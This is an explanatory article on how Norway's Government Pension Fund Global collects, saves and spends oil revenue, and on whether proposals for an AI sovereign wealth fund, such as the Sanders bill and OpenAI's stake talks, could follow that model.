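# Norway's oil fund as a model for managing windfall gains from AI

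## How Norway saves its oil revenue and limits what it spends

The Government Pension Fund Global, which Norwegians mostly call the oil fund, is a sovereign wealth fund, meaning an investment fund owned by a state. It is the largest in the world, at more than $2 trillion in late 2026. The Norwegian state pays its income from oil and gas into the fund and invests the money abroad. Each year it takes out for its budget roughly what it expects the investments to earn after inflation, so that the savings will outlast the oil and gas.

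Oil money is a windfall, a large gain in income that exceeds the normal trend and may not last. Governments have often managed windfalls badly, hiring staff and making promises in good years that they still have to honor after the price drops. A commission that the Norwegian government appointed in 2021 to study the fund's future traced the present system partly to hard lessons from Norway's and other countries' experience in the 1970s and 1980s. Since 2025, politicians, AI companies and commentators have cited the fund as a model for managing the profits of advanced AI. Whether the model transfers depends on how its parts work, starting with how the state obtains the money.

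### Collecting the rent

Resource rent is the profit left from extracting a natural resource after all costs, including a normal return on the capital invested. If a barrel of oil sells for $70, and drilling, transport and a normal return come to $30, the other $40 is rent. The company would still pump the oil if it kept only a small part of that $40, so a state can tax rent heavily without driving away production, provided it leaves investors their normal return.

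The idea is older than Norwegian oil. Vedum (2024), in *Financing change*, a speech he gave as Norway's finance minister, followed it back to the American economist Henry George, who argued in 1879 that the public should own the rise in land values that a new railway brings. George's thinking reached Norway while investors were buying up its waterfalls for hydropower. By 1906 foreigners owned three quarters of the falls that industry had developed. Opponents of national control warned that it would scare off capital the country badly needed. They lost, and when companies found oil in 1969 parliament applied the same reasoning offshore. (Vedum went on to ask whether the personal data behind digital platforms and AI models might be a resource of the same sort.)

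The state collects petroleum revenue in three ways. First, it taxes oil companies' profits through the ordinary corporate tax of 22 per cent and a special petroleum tax, which together bring the marginal rate to 78 per cent. The special tax lets companies deduct investment at once instead of over many years, so the state in effect shares the cost of a new platform as well as the profit from it. This is why such a high rate has not stopped companies from drilling. Second, the state holds direct shares in many fields, where it pays its portion of the costs and takes the same portion of the income. Third, it owns 67 per cent of Equinor, the largest producer on the Norwegian shelf, and receives dividends like any other shareholder.

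The Norwegian state earns a large share of its petroleum revenue from ownership, not only from its well-known petroleum tax. In *Fiscal policy in 2026*, Norway's Ministry of Finance expected NOK 302.5 billion from petroleum taxes that year and NOK 254.9 billion from other petroleum revenue, mainly from the state's shares in oil and gas fields and its Equinor dividend. After subtracting NOK 36.1 billion of state spending on petroleum activities, the ministry expected a net cash flow of NOK 521.3 billion, down from NOK 702.2 billion in 2024. A government that spent this income as it came in would have had to find NOK 181 billion elsewhere within two years.

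### Saving it abroad

The state's entire net cash flow from oil goes into the Norwegian fund. Parliament created the fund in 1990, but the first money arrived in 1996. Despite the word "pension" in its name, the fund has no defined liabilities, and no pensioner has a claim on it. The Norwegian government's *Government Pension Fund Global (GPFG)* describes it as an instrument for general saving.

The fund invests all of its capital abroad, in foreign currency. This reduces risk, because the state already depends on the Norwegian economy for taxes, and shares in domestic companies would tend to lose value in the same years that tax revenue fell short. It also limits the effect of oil income on the exchange rate. If the state converted all its oil income into kroner and spent it at home, demand for kroner would push up the currency, and the spending would push up wages. Norwegian fish, metals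 and machinery would then cost more abroad, exporters would shrink, and the country would have fewer other industries to live on once the oil ran down. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the trouble Dutch manufacturers had following gas discoveries in the Netherlands. Saving in dollars and euros avoids most of the upward pressure on the krone, and only the money spent through the budget reaches the Norwegian economy.

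In 2022, the Norwegian government's commission described the result as converting wealth from oil and gas in the ground into a range of financial assets in other countries. It acknowledged that risk remained. Norway has exchanged much of its exposure to the oil price for exposure to world stock markets, and its exposure to stocks has grown as the fund's share of equities has risen from zero to 70 per cent.

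### Who decides

The Storting, Norway's parliament, has by law made the Ministry of Finance responsible for the fund. The ministry writes the investment mandate, which centres on a benchmark index. This is a list of shares and bonds in fixed proportions, built on indices from the commercial providers FTSE Russell and Bloomberg. Norges Bank, the central bank, runs the portfolio through its investment arm, Norges Bank Investment Management. The managers may depart from the benchmark only within narrow limits. Politicians therefore set the broad strategy and the ethical rules but do not pick companies.

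The fund's managers hold small stakes in thousands of companies, including the large AI and chip firms. The mandate caps the fund's holding at 10 per cent of the voting shares in any one listed company. The fund can vote and complain like other large shareholders, but it cannot take control of a business, so foreign governments have less reason to fear a takeover by the Norwegian state.

The fund's objective is also financial, to earn the highest return at an acceptable level of risk. According to the Norwegian government's commission, the fund is not a tool for regional, industrial, climate or foreign policy. A government that wants to support a region or an industry has to put the expense in the budget, where parliament can weigh it against other spending. The commission said the fund had kept broad political support partly because of this separation, and partly because all petroleum revenue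 goes into the fund and money is taken out only through the budget.

### The fiscal rule

In 2001 the government proposed, and parliament endorsed, a guideline that spending from the fund should over time match the fund's expected real return, meaning the return after inflation. They estimated that return at 4 per cent a year. In 2017 the government judged that future returns would be lower and cut the figure to 3 per cent, starting with the 2018 budget.

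Norway officially measures fund spending by the structural non-oil deficit, which is the budget deficit without oil revenue, adjusted for the business cycle. This can differ considerably from the amount withdrawn from the fund. For 2026, the ministry planned to transfer NOK 452.2 billion from the fund but reported fund spending of NOK 579.4 billion. Most of the difference came from a change in the collection of withholding tax, which would bring the last instalment for 2025 and nearly all of the tax for 2026 into the same budget year. The ministry excluded this one-time gain, which made up most of a NOK 94.2 billion accounting correction, and made smaller adjustments for tax receipts, unemployment benefits and income from Norges Bank. Without such corrections, a government could use a temporary rise in revenue to justify permanent spending.

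The size of the fund itself follows from simple accounting:

*next year's fund = this year's fund + petroleum cash flow + investment return − transfer to the budget*

The ministry assumed a fund of NOK 20,500 billion at the start of 2026. Adding NOK 521 billion of petroleum cash flow and a 3 per cent real return of NOK 615 billion, then subtracting the actual transfer of NOK 452 billion, gives about NOK 21,180 billion at the end of the year in constant prices. The rule's logic is that once petroleum cash flow falls to zero, as it one day will, a transfer equal to the real return will preserve the fund's purchasing power indefinitely. Market movements can already affect the fund more than petroleum cash flow does. A 10 per cent fall in the markets would reduce the fund by NOK 2,050 billion, nearly four times the year's petroleum cash flow.

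Under the guideline, governments may spend more than 3 per cent of the fund's value in a recession. After a large change in that value, they should adjust spending gradually over several years, so that a market crash does not immediately lead to cuts in hospitals and schools. In a slump, spending rises while the fund may be losing value, and both raise the percentage spent. Governments should therefore stay below 3 per cent in good and normal years. Norway's Ministry of Finance has estimated that spending 2.7 per cent in normal times averages about 3 per cent in the long run.

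### What the budgets have taken out

The 2026 proposal was to spend NOK 579.4 billion, or 2.8 per cent of the fund's assumed value of NOK 20,500 billion. This was about NOK 36 billion below the 3 per cent level. Parliament adopted a slightly higher figure in December 2025. In May 2026, *Key figures in the Revised National Budget 2026* (2026), from Norway's Ministry of Finance, put planned spending at NOK 579 billion and the share at 2.7 per cent. The share fell mainly because the fund had started the year larger than estimated in the autumn, according to the Norwegian government's *Revidert nasjonalbudsjett 2026* (2026). In the settlement on the revised budget, the governing Labour Party and its four partners returned spending to the level parliament had adopted in December, according to Arbeiderpartiet's *Enighet om revidert nasjonalbudsjett 2026*. That level was still within 2.7 per cent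 of the fund.

The government proposed spending NOK 608.4 billion of oil money in 2027, again 2.7 per cent of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). That implies a fund of roughly NOK 22,500 billion, or about NOK 4 million for each inhabitant.

| Budget | Fund spending (NOK billion) | Share of the fund | 3 per cent of the fund (NOK billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
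| 2026, proposal | 579.4 | 2.8% | 615 |
| 2026, adopted | 584.0 | 2.8% | 615 |
| 2026, May revision | 579.0 | 2.7% | about 640 |
| 2027, proposal | 608.4 | 2.7% | about 675 |
| 2027, November deal | about 616 | 2.7% | about 675 |

The figures of 640 and 675 are approximate, since they rest on percentages with a single decimal.

The budget in the last row required negotiation. Labour governs without a majority, and on 25 November 2026 it agreed with three other parties to raise fund spending by NOK 7.4 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026). Arbeiderpartiet's *Enighet om budsjett* gave spending as an unchanged 2.7 per cent of the fund, which is reasonable because the increase is only about 0.03 per cent of the fund. The Greens refused to sign because of a cut in fuel taxes, according to News in English's *Climate issues stall state budget pact* (2026), and without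 them the deal had no majority. They joined on 7 December, when Arbeiderpartiet, Sosialistisk Venstreparti, Senterpartiet, Rødt and Miljøpartiet de Grønne's *Budsjettavtale om statsbudsjettet for 2027* (2026) added limits on new oil exploration near the Arctic sea ice. The parties had disagreed about diesel, bus fares and the postal service, and the withdrawal rate did not change.

Norwegians benefit from the fund's income through public services and lower taxes than those services would otherwise require, rather than through direct payments. For example, the extra money in the November deal pays for hospitals, nursery staff, cheaper public transport and dental treatment for people over 75.

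Unlike Norway, Alaska pays residents directly from its fund. Its voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, and since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend, in most recent years between about $1,000 and $2,000. A dividend gives residents a visible stake in the fund and lets households decide how to spend the money. But since 2018 Alaska has also drawn on the fund to pay for its government, and legislators now argue every year over how to divide the draw between dividends and services. In Norway, the money goes into the general budget, so legislators debate its use as part of the ordinary budget process.

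### How well the rule has held

The 3 per cent guideline is a political commitment rather than a law, so a parliamentary majority could abandon it in a single budget. Governments have mostly kept to it. Spending rose above the guideline after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic in 2020, as the rule allows in recessions, and later fell back below it. Spending was 2.6 per cent of the fund in 2024 and, on the ministry's revised figures, the same in 2025.

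Keeping to a percentage is easy, though, when the fund is growing quickly. The fund more than doubled between the start of 2020 and the start of 2026. Between 2024 and the 2026 budget proposal, spending from the fund rose from NOK 410 billion to NOK 579 billion, or by about a third after inflation, while its share of the fund rose only from 2.6 to 2.8 per cent. Fund money now covers more than a quarter of the state's budget, compared with about a fifth when the Norwegian government's commission reported in 2022. The rule has protected the capital but has done much less to limit the growth of public spending, because a percentage limit allows more spending as the fund's value rises.

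The commission acknowledged that luck had helped, because the fund bought many of its shares at moderate prices before a long run of good returns. It thought future returns would probably be lower and pressure to make withdrawals greater. In 2025, the fund fell from above NOK 20,000 billion in February to just under NOK 18,000 billion in April. A lasting loss of that size would lower the 3 per cent level by at least NOK 60 billion a year. The market recovered by the summer, and the government did not have to cut anything. Nobody yet knows how well Norway would keep its commitment through a decade of poor returns, with a quarter of the budget depending on the fund.

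## Who proposes an AI fund, and how it would collect the money

The Norwegian state owned its oil before any company drilled for it. AI companies already exist and belong to their shareholders, so anyone who proposes an AI fund has to explain how the state would get the money. Some proposals would force companies to hand over shares, and some rely on companies to offer them. Others would tax profits or models, or have the state buy shares like any other investor. Most are meant to collect AI rent, the profit from AI above what investors and developers need to keep supplying it. The size of that rent is uncertain.

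### Taking shares by law

The most detailed plan comes from Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont. In June 2026 he introduced a bill for a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, which they would pay in their own stock. He cites Norway as a precedent in a New York Times op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, where he wrote that Norway had chosen to use its oil wealth for the whole population instead of letting a few oil executives pocket it. His Senate office repeats the comparison in its press release for the bill, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

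The tax would fall on companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that "AI services" covers developing and selling models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a threshold the commerce secretary would adjust each year. Companies would have to pay within 90 days of the bill becoming law or, for younger companies, within 90 days of first meeting the definition of a taxable company.

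Many of these companies also have other businesses, such as Google's advertising and Amazon's shops and warehouses. The bill would make them split off their AI business, also within 90 days, so that the public received half of that business and no share of the rest. The two resulting companies could not own or lend to each other, or share directors. Ninety days is very little time for such a split, and it is hard to say which company would get a product like Google's search engine, now that AI models write part of its answers.

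Sanders's summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, also includes rules against inversion, in which a company moves its legal home abroad but keeps its business where it was. A company would still owe the tax if its managers remained in the United States or if most of its shareholders stayed the same. Customers who bought more than $25 million of AI services would have to report the purchase to the tax authority, which would make it harder for sellers to hide their size.

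Sanders's office puts the value of the shares at $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are together worth about $14 trillion. In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, at $852 billion, or about 6 per cent of that total. Much of the estimate must therefore come from larger companies that sell chips and cloud computing. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, the bill is unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress.

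### Shares that companies offer

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI suggested a milder version, a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings, including people who own no shares. OpenAI's web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in early talks to give the US government 5 per cent of the company. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), other leading AI companies would put the same share of their equity into a common government vehicle, and Congress would probably have to approve it. OpenAI's executives had in mind Alaska's fund, which pays yearly dividends, rather than Norway's. At the March valuation, OpenAI's 5 per cent would be worth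 $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Sanders in June. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported that Altman wanted the public to own part of the industry but could not support a stake of 50 per cent.

President Trump liked the general idea. He told reporters in June that the public could become a partner in AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). His cabinet had not settled where the shares would go. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts the government seeds for children. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund.

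It was also unclear whether any company besides OpenAI would give anything. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*, an unnamed source told Reuters on the day of the Financial Times report that the administration had held no such talks with Anthropic. A company that gives away 5 per cent while its rivals give nothing puts its shareholders at a disadvantage, so companies may refuse to join a voluntary scheme unless nearly all their rivals join too. The talks also took place under some pressure. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that the White House was deciding at the time when OpenAI could release its most powerful models.

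The reports of these talks date from summer 2026, and none describes an agreement. In October, the blogger Cameron (2026) still described the AI wealth fund in *Silicon Valley Socialism* as an idea under discussion, and considered it a bad one.

### Taxing profits or models

The writer Dror Poleg draws the closest parallel with Norway. In *How to Tax AI Profits*, he argued that the United States should treat innovation as Norway treats oil, by encouraging it, taking part of the windfall and saving the proceeds out of politicians' reach. His "National Success Fund" would receive a fixed share of capital gains tax, unusually high corporate tax receipts and revenue from stock market listings, plus levies on data centres.

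Apart from the levies, these are mostly taxes that the government already collects and spends. Norway could save its oil revenue because it had money to spare. The US government runs a large deficit, so it would have to borrow, cut spending or raise taxes to cover every dollar it moved into a fund. Economists on the left and right have made this objection to an American fund, according to the British magazine Prospect. Sanders's bill initially avoids the problem because the government would receive shares it does not already own.

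In a column for Bloomberg Law, the tax attorney Andrew Leahey proposed a tax on each of a model's parameters, the numbers it adjusts in training. He cites Norway and its 78 per cent rate, but bases his tax on the severance tax that Alaska charges on oil as companies extract it. In his view, each parameter holds a fraction of the human knowledge a company has extracted, much as each barrel holds a fraction of the oil. He would start at millionths or billionths of a penny per parameter and expects the tax to raise tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from each large model.

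These figures are inconsistent. At a millionth of a penny per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would owe $10,000. Raising even $10 million from it would require a rate a thousand times higher. A tax on size would also encourage companies to build smaller models and train them for longer, and a company would owe it whether or not the model ever made a profit. Norway avoids this second problem by taxing oil companies' profits.

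Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a collection of ideas that the company did not necessarily endorse, does not mention Norway, but it includes a suggestion from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces and its developer sells. They argued that a tax on computing hardware might work better if AI systems themselves one day consumed much of the economy's output, but conceded that a hardware tax would distort investment.

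### Buying shares on the market

All these methods require power over AI companies, which most countries lack, but a state without an AI industry can still buy shares. Anthropic also listed this option, for a future in which AI causes dramatic job losses and takes an outsized share of the economy. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* raised the idea again in June 2026, mentioning "sovereign wealth models" as one possible response to unprecedented unemployment. Sanders cites both Anthropic and OpenAI as supporters of a public fund, but neither company had done much more than call the idea worth discussing.

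Jones (2026), in *Norway Should Buy OpenAI*, takes the idea furthest. He proposes that the Norwegian fund buy all of OpenAI, then valued at around $800 billion, and later transfer it to an international institution. He admits that the fund would have to sell 40 per cent of its portfolio and break its mandate, and he expects the US government to block the sale. The proposal is deliberately implausible and meant to widen the range of ideas under discussion. Haraldsen (2026), in *Kan Oljefondet bygge Norges KI-fremtid?*, asks whether Norway could repeat its oil strategy with AI and suggests using money from the fund to develop the technology at home, which would reverse the policy of investing only abroad.

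Smaller purchases are easy. The Norwegian fund already holds small stakes in the large AI and chip companies, and Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. But buying shares doesn't capture the rent that investors already expect, because the share price includes it. A fund that pays the full price earns an ordinary return if AI does as well as investors expect, and an extraordinary one only if it does better. The shares would still be useful insurance for a country whose workers might lose from rapid progress in AI, but the country must already have savings to buy them.

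| Proposal | Precedent its supporters name | What the state gives up at the start | If AI profits disappoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each large company's shares, by law | Norway, Alaska | Nothing | The shares lose value |
| 5 per cent of shares, as a gift | Alaska | Nothing | The shares lose value |
| A portion of tax receipts | Norway | Money for the current budget | Receipts fall |
| A tax per model parameter | Alaska, Norway | Nothing | Companies still owe the tax |
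| Purchase of OpenAI | Norway | About $800 billion of other investments | The fund loses part of what it paid |

### A resource the state does not own

According to Leddy, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the funds in Norway and Alaska hold revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. This matters for investment as well as fairness. An oil company that applies for a Norwegian licence knows the state will take most of the profit, and the company can choose not to invest. The people who financed today's AI companies invested before anyone had proposed taking half the shares.

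A one-time tax on existing companies might do little damage to later investment if investors believed that the government would never repeat it. The Sanders bill makes this hard to believe, because each new company would owe half its shares once its AI sales reached $200 million. Below that threshold a company would owe nothing, so some founders would presumably stop growing their companies, or sell to a foreign buyer, just before reaching it.

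Norway's tax rate is much higher, yet it deters investors less than a 50 per cent tax on shares would. If an investor puts $100 million into a project that will be worth $150 million and the state then takes half the shares, the investor is left with $75 million, a loss of a quarter. If the state instead takes half the proceeds but also bears half the cost through tax deductions, the investor spends $50 million and receives $75 million, the same 50 per cent return as without the tax. Norway's special petroleum tax works roughly this way, whereas Sanders would give the public half the value without having it pay half the cost.

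### Companies can leave, and oil fields cannot

If an oil company leaves Norway, the oil stays and another company will extract it. An AI company's main assets are its staff, models and computing capacity, much of which can move. The inversion rules in the Sanders bill would apply to an existing company that reincorporated abroad, but not to a group of researchers who resigned and started a new company in London or Singapore with new investors.

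A multinational can shift profits to a low-tax country by assigning its patents and software to a subsidiary there and having the rest of the group pay to use them. Anthropic included a remedy from the tax scholar David Gamage, who would tax a multinational and its subsidiaries as one business and divide the tax base among places according to where the customers are. This would make profits harder to shift, because a company can move a patent to Ireland but not its American customers. The same rule would let countries without AI developers tax part of the profit that AI companies earn from their residents.

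### Whether collective knowledge makes AI a public resource

The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, raised a different objection to the Sanders bill. It argued that AI, unlike Norwegian oil, is not a natural resource, because its value depends on continued innovation by private firms in competitive global markets. If a heavy tax discourages drilling, the oil will still be in the ground in ten years. But a heavy tax on AI companies could mean that nobody develops the next model, or that it is developed elsewhere.

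Sanders had already argued in the op-ed that AI companies trained their models on books, code, journalism and conversations that millions of people produced, mostly without asking or paying them. He calls this accumulated knowledge a public resource "far more valuable than oil" and concludes that the public should share in the wealth it generates.

The argument gives the public a reasonable claim to some of the money, because AI companies depended on work they did not pay for and their founders cannot claim to have created all of the value. But it does not justify setting the share at half. It also does not justify giving the money to Americans, since people all over the world wrote the text. If the companies took the work of particular authors, the obvious remedy is to pay those authors. The bill would also tax data centre operators and robot makers, and it is less clear what they owe the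 world's writers.

Unlike a barrel of oil, a book that one company has used for training is still available to all the others. When many developers can use the same material, competition tends to pass its value on to customers through lower prices, so the material earns little rent even if every developer depends on it. An AI company's unusually high profits are more likely to come from something its rivals lack, such as better researchers, more chips or a large customer base.

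Most importantly, the reply does not answer the Hoover Institution's point about incentives. Even if the public has a just claim to a share of AI profits, collecting it in the wrong way can lead companies to build less AI. But the Hoover Institution did not estimate how much investment a tax would deter, and its objection does not rule out every tax on AI. Oil companies in Norway also had to innovate to drill in deep, stormy water, and they did so under a very high tax that let them deduct the cost.

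### Telling rent from a normal return

To tax rent and spare the normal return, a government has to tell the two apart. This is manageable for an oil field, because the world market sets the price and the tax authority can inspect the cost of platforms and wells. It is harder for AI, which is riskier and changes faster. If investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI companies, nine fail, and the tenth becomes worth $12 billion, the survivor viewed alone appears to have made a windfall of $11 billion. Across all ten companies, however, the investors have earned 20 per cent, which is not excessive given the risk. If the state took half of the survivor, they would be left with $6 billion after investing $10 billion.

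There may also be little profit to tax for now. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies were not profitable. This is an argument for taking shares, which are a claim on future profits. Officials would not have to estimate each year's rent or the company's value, because half the shares are worth half the company, whatever its value turns out to be. But the value of shares also includes the money investors put in and the normal return on it, so a tax on shares takes part of those along with the rent.

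Developers may pass some of the rent on to scarce staff as salaries or to chip makers as high prices. South Korea is collecting this rent from the chip makers, and its new fund will draw on tax revenue from the AI chip boom.

### What cannot move

Electricity and sites to use it are the AI inputs most like an oil field. Liam Byrne, a British member of parliament, built a proposal around them in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). He called for a National AI Dividend Fund that would receive part of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help to create private value. Grid connections are the clearest example. In July 2026 the British energy regulator counted another 315 data centre projects that had applied for one, though some were probably speculative. Companies such as Microsoft were being offered connection dates as late as 2033. A place near the front of the queue is very valuable,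 and the company that receives it has done little to create that value. The state could auction such places or exchange them for shares. Norway's resource policy began with a similar asset, the waterfalls that investors wanted for hydropower.

There is a limit, however, to what a state can charge for sites and power. If a British site saves a company £50 million a year compared with the next best site, in France, Britain can charge at most £50 million a year before the company goes to France. Once the company has built its data centre, the state could demand more, but other companies would notice and build elsewhere. The rent from sites and power is also only a small part of what investors hope to earn from AI, and it would go to places with spare electricity, which may not be where AI puts people out of work.

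A larger rent might come from market power. If two or three companies supplied most of the world's AI and could charge well above their costs, a government could tax the excess without giving them much reason to supply less. The government might do better to encourage competitors, which would bring prices down. The Hoover Institution describes the AI market as highly competitive, while Sanders expects a handful of billionaires to dominate it. If competition stays strong, most of the gains will go to AI's users and a fund will have little rent to collect. But if a few companies dominate, the fund could be very large, and there would be less reason to worry that taxing them would stifle innovation.

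## What an AI fund would own and who would control it

Norway receives its oil revenue as cash and can buy any shares it chooses, so it exchanges one risky asset for small stakes across the world economy. Sanders's fund would receive shares in AI companies and could buy other assets only by selling them, which the bill does not require. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a fund "consisting of the shares of the AI companies". If the fund kept those shares, its holdings would be concentrated in one industry, and its value would fall whenever investors expected less profit from AI.

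Norges Bank recommended that Norway's oil fund sell its oil and gas shares to make the state's wealth less vulnerable, according to the World Economic Forum's *Norway's Central Bank has recommended oil and gas holdings are removed from* (2017). The same reasoning applies to AI shares in a country whose tax receipts already depend on AI companies.

### One industry or many

One argument for still holding AI shares is that they partly insure the public. If AI makes its developers rich by replacing workers, the shares will rise as wages and income tax fall. If AI disappoints, the fund shrinks but people keep their jobs. The insurance fails, though, if AI replaces many workers while competition keeps developers' profits low. The gains then go to the businesses that use AI and to their customers, and a fund that owns only developers misses them. OpenAI's public wealth fund would give better protection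 in that case because it would invest more broadly and could also own the banks and retailers that cut their costs with AI.

The Sanders fund could diversify too, but at a high cost. To reduce AI to a quarter of its portfolio, it would have to sell $5.25 trillion of its $7 trillion in shares, more than twice the value of the entire Norwegian fund. GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles* warned that Norway could lose money by selling just $103 billion of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. If the American sales pushed prices down by 20 per cent, the fund would receive about $1 trillion less than the shares were worth beforehand. Selling over 20 years would probably bring better prices, but the fund would remain concentrated in AI for much of that time.

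The fund would also lose control, because diversifying would cut its stake in each company from 50 to 12.5 per cent. Even without diversifying, it would probably have to sell shares to make its yearly payments, since fast-growing companies tend to pay small dividends or none. If it sold a twentieth of its shares each year, its stake would halve in about 14 years. A fund that began with OpenAI's 5 per cent would have little voting power from the start.

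### How far a world index still spreads the risk

Diversification also protects less than it used to, because AI companies now make up a large part of world share indices. The Norwegian fund returned 9.4 per cent, or NOK 1,753 billion, in the first half of 2026 and ended June at NOK 22,683 billion, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026). Technology companies made up 32.2 per cent of its shares, or about 23 per cent of the whole fund. These holdings earned NOK 1,065 billion, more than all other sectors combined, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's presentation *First half 2026* (2026). Nine of the ten companies that contributed most make chips or the machines that produce them, and the top two were South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix.

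The fund's largest holding is Nvidia, the AI chip designer. *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (Business Today, 2026) put the stake at 1.28 per cent of the company, worth $62 billion. *Norway $2.3 trillion fund posts best quarter since 2020* (Skjeseth, 2026) reported that the ten largest holdings make up 20 per cent of the fund, and American investments 55 per cent. This exposure to AI comes from the index the fund follows, not from a decision to bet on AI. The index weights companies by market value, so when a company's share price doubles, its weight in the fund nearly doubles without anyone buying more.

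The fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, warned in August 2026 that a massive loss in an extreme market collapse was "not completely improbable", according to DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026). He was also concerned about a ten-year slump that reduced both tax revenue and transfers from the fund. He called this "the ultimate test of the fund model", as quoted in Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*.

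In *Stress testing*, the fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, estimates what an AI crash would cost the fund, based on its portfolio at the end of 2025. In this scenario, the huge investment in AI fails to raise productivity as investors expect. Investors then lower their forecasts of company profits and demand a higher return for holding shares, and the losses spread as households feel poorer and credit tightens. Central banks cut interest rates, which raises bond prices.

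| Investments | Value at end of 2025 (NOK billion) | Assumed change | Gain or loss (NOK billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 14,844 | −53% | −7,888 |
| Bonds | 5,655 | +10% | +582 |
| Real estate and infrastructure | 853 | −16% | −133 |
| Whole fund, including cash and currency positions | 21,286 | −35% | −7,439 |

The managers choose severe and unlikely scenarios, so this is not a forecast. The loss is larger than the 30 per cent they calculate for a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis, and about twice the 18 per cent they had estimated a year earlier. They made the newer scenario more severe because AI investment had grown and the market had become more concentrated. After such a loss, the NOK 579 billion that Norway planned to spend from the fund in 2026 would be 4.2 per cent of the fund's value. A fund that held only AI shares would presumably lose more than the 53 per cent assumed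 for shares in general, which would reduce Sanders's $7 trillion to less than $3.3 trillion.

Bonds might help less than the scenario assumes. In the third quarter of 2026, the fund lost 3.5 per cent on its bonds because interest rates rose, while its shares gained only 0.5 per cent, according to The Jakarta Post's *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter* (2026). NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) reports that the fund as a whole lost 0.5 per cent and ended September at NOK 22,014 billion. If an AI crash came at a time of high inflation, central banks might be slow to cut rates.

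Norway's finance ministry asked the central bank, Norges Bank, about this concentration. The bank's reply, *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), advised against limiting how much of the index any company, sector or country may take up. A limit on technology would miss companies in other sectors whose share prices also depend on AI, and a limit on single companies would stop working if a company split in two. The bank also calculated that tighter limits on single companies would have lowered returns since 1994, but this is weak evidence about the future because the largest companies did unusually well in those years. The bank noted that the American market was similarly concentrated in the late 1960s and around 2000, and that about a decade of weak returns followed each time, though it thought two cases were too few to draw conclusions from. It recommended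 accepting the risk and considering more unlisted investments over time.

### Investing at home, and investing in debt

Norway invests abroad partly to protect its exporters from a stronger currency. This matters less for the United States. An American company that hands over shares does not bring foreign money into the budget, and $7 trillion is less than a quarter of annual American output. The Norwegian fund was worth almost four times the annual output of mainland Norway in 2021, according to the Norwegian government's commission, so Norway could not have invested that much at home without buying most of the country's assets.

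Norway's other reason, spreading risk, applies to any country, but foreign shares would give an American fund only limited protection. Shares in Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would fall along with those of their American customers. Since more than half of the Norwegian fund's investments are in the United States, an American fund that invested only abroad would also miss much of the world market. Both of Norway's reasons apply more strongly to South Korea, a smaller economy that depends heavily on exporting chips.

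If a government that runs a deficit, such as that of the United States, borrows to buy shares, it is betting that the shares will earn more than it pays in interest. If it borrows $100 billion at 4 per cent and the shares return 6 per cent, it gains $2 billion a year. If the shares then fall by 35 per cent, it loses $35 billion, more than 17 years of those gains, and still owes the $100 billion.

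Sanders's fund would get its shares without borrowing, but keeping them would still be much like borrowing to invest, because the government could instead sell them and repay some of its debt. This can be reasonable, because shares have usually returned more than governments pay in interest, and a state can wait longer than a household for prices to recover. But a slump increases the deficit, so the government would need to borrow more just as the fund was losing value, and Congress might then insist on selling shares at low prices.

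### A shareholder that stays in the background

The Norwegian fund owns an average of about 1.5 per cent of each listed company, and its mandate prevents it from taking control of any. In the first half of 2026 its managers voted at 6,899 shareholder meetings and held 2,058 meetings with companies, according to Norges Bank Investment Management. They aim only for financial returns, within ethical limits such as a ban on investing in makers of nuclear weapons.

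Norway has found these limits harder to apply to the largest technology companies. In November 2025 parliament suspended ethical exclusions because it feared that the fund's Council on Ethics might recommend excluding Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft for providing services to the Israeli government. The three companies made up more than 5 per cent of the fund, a concentration that increased its financial risk and would also have made excluding them expensive.

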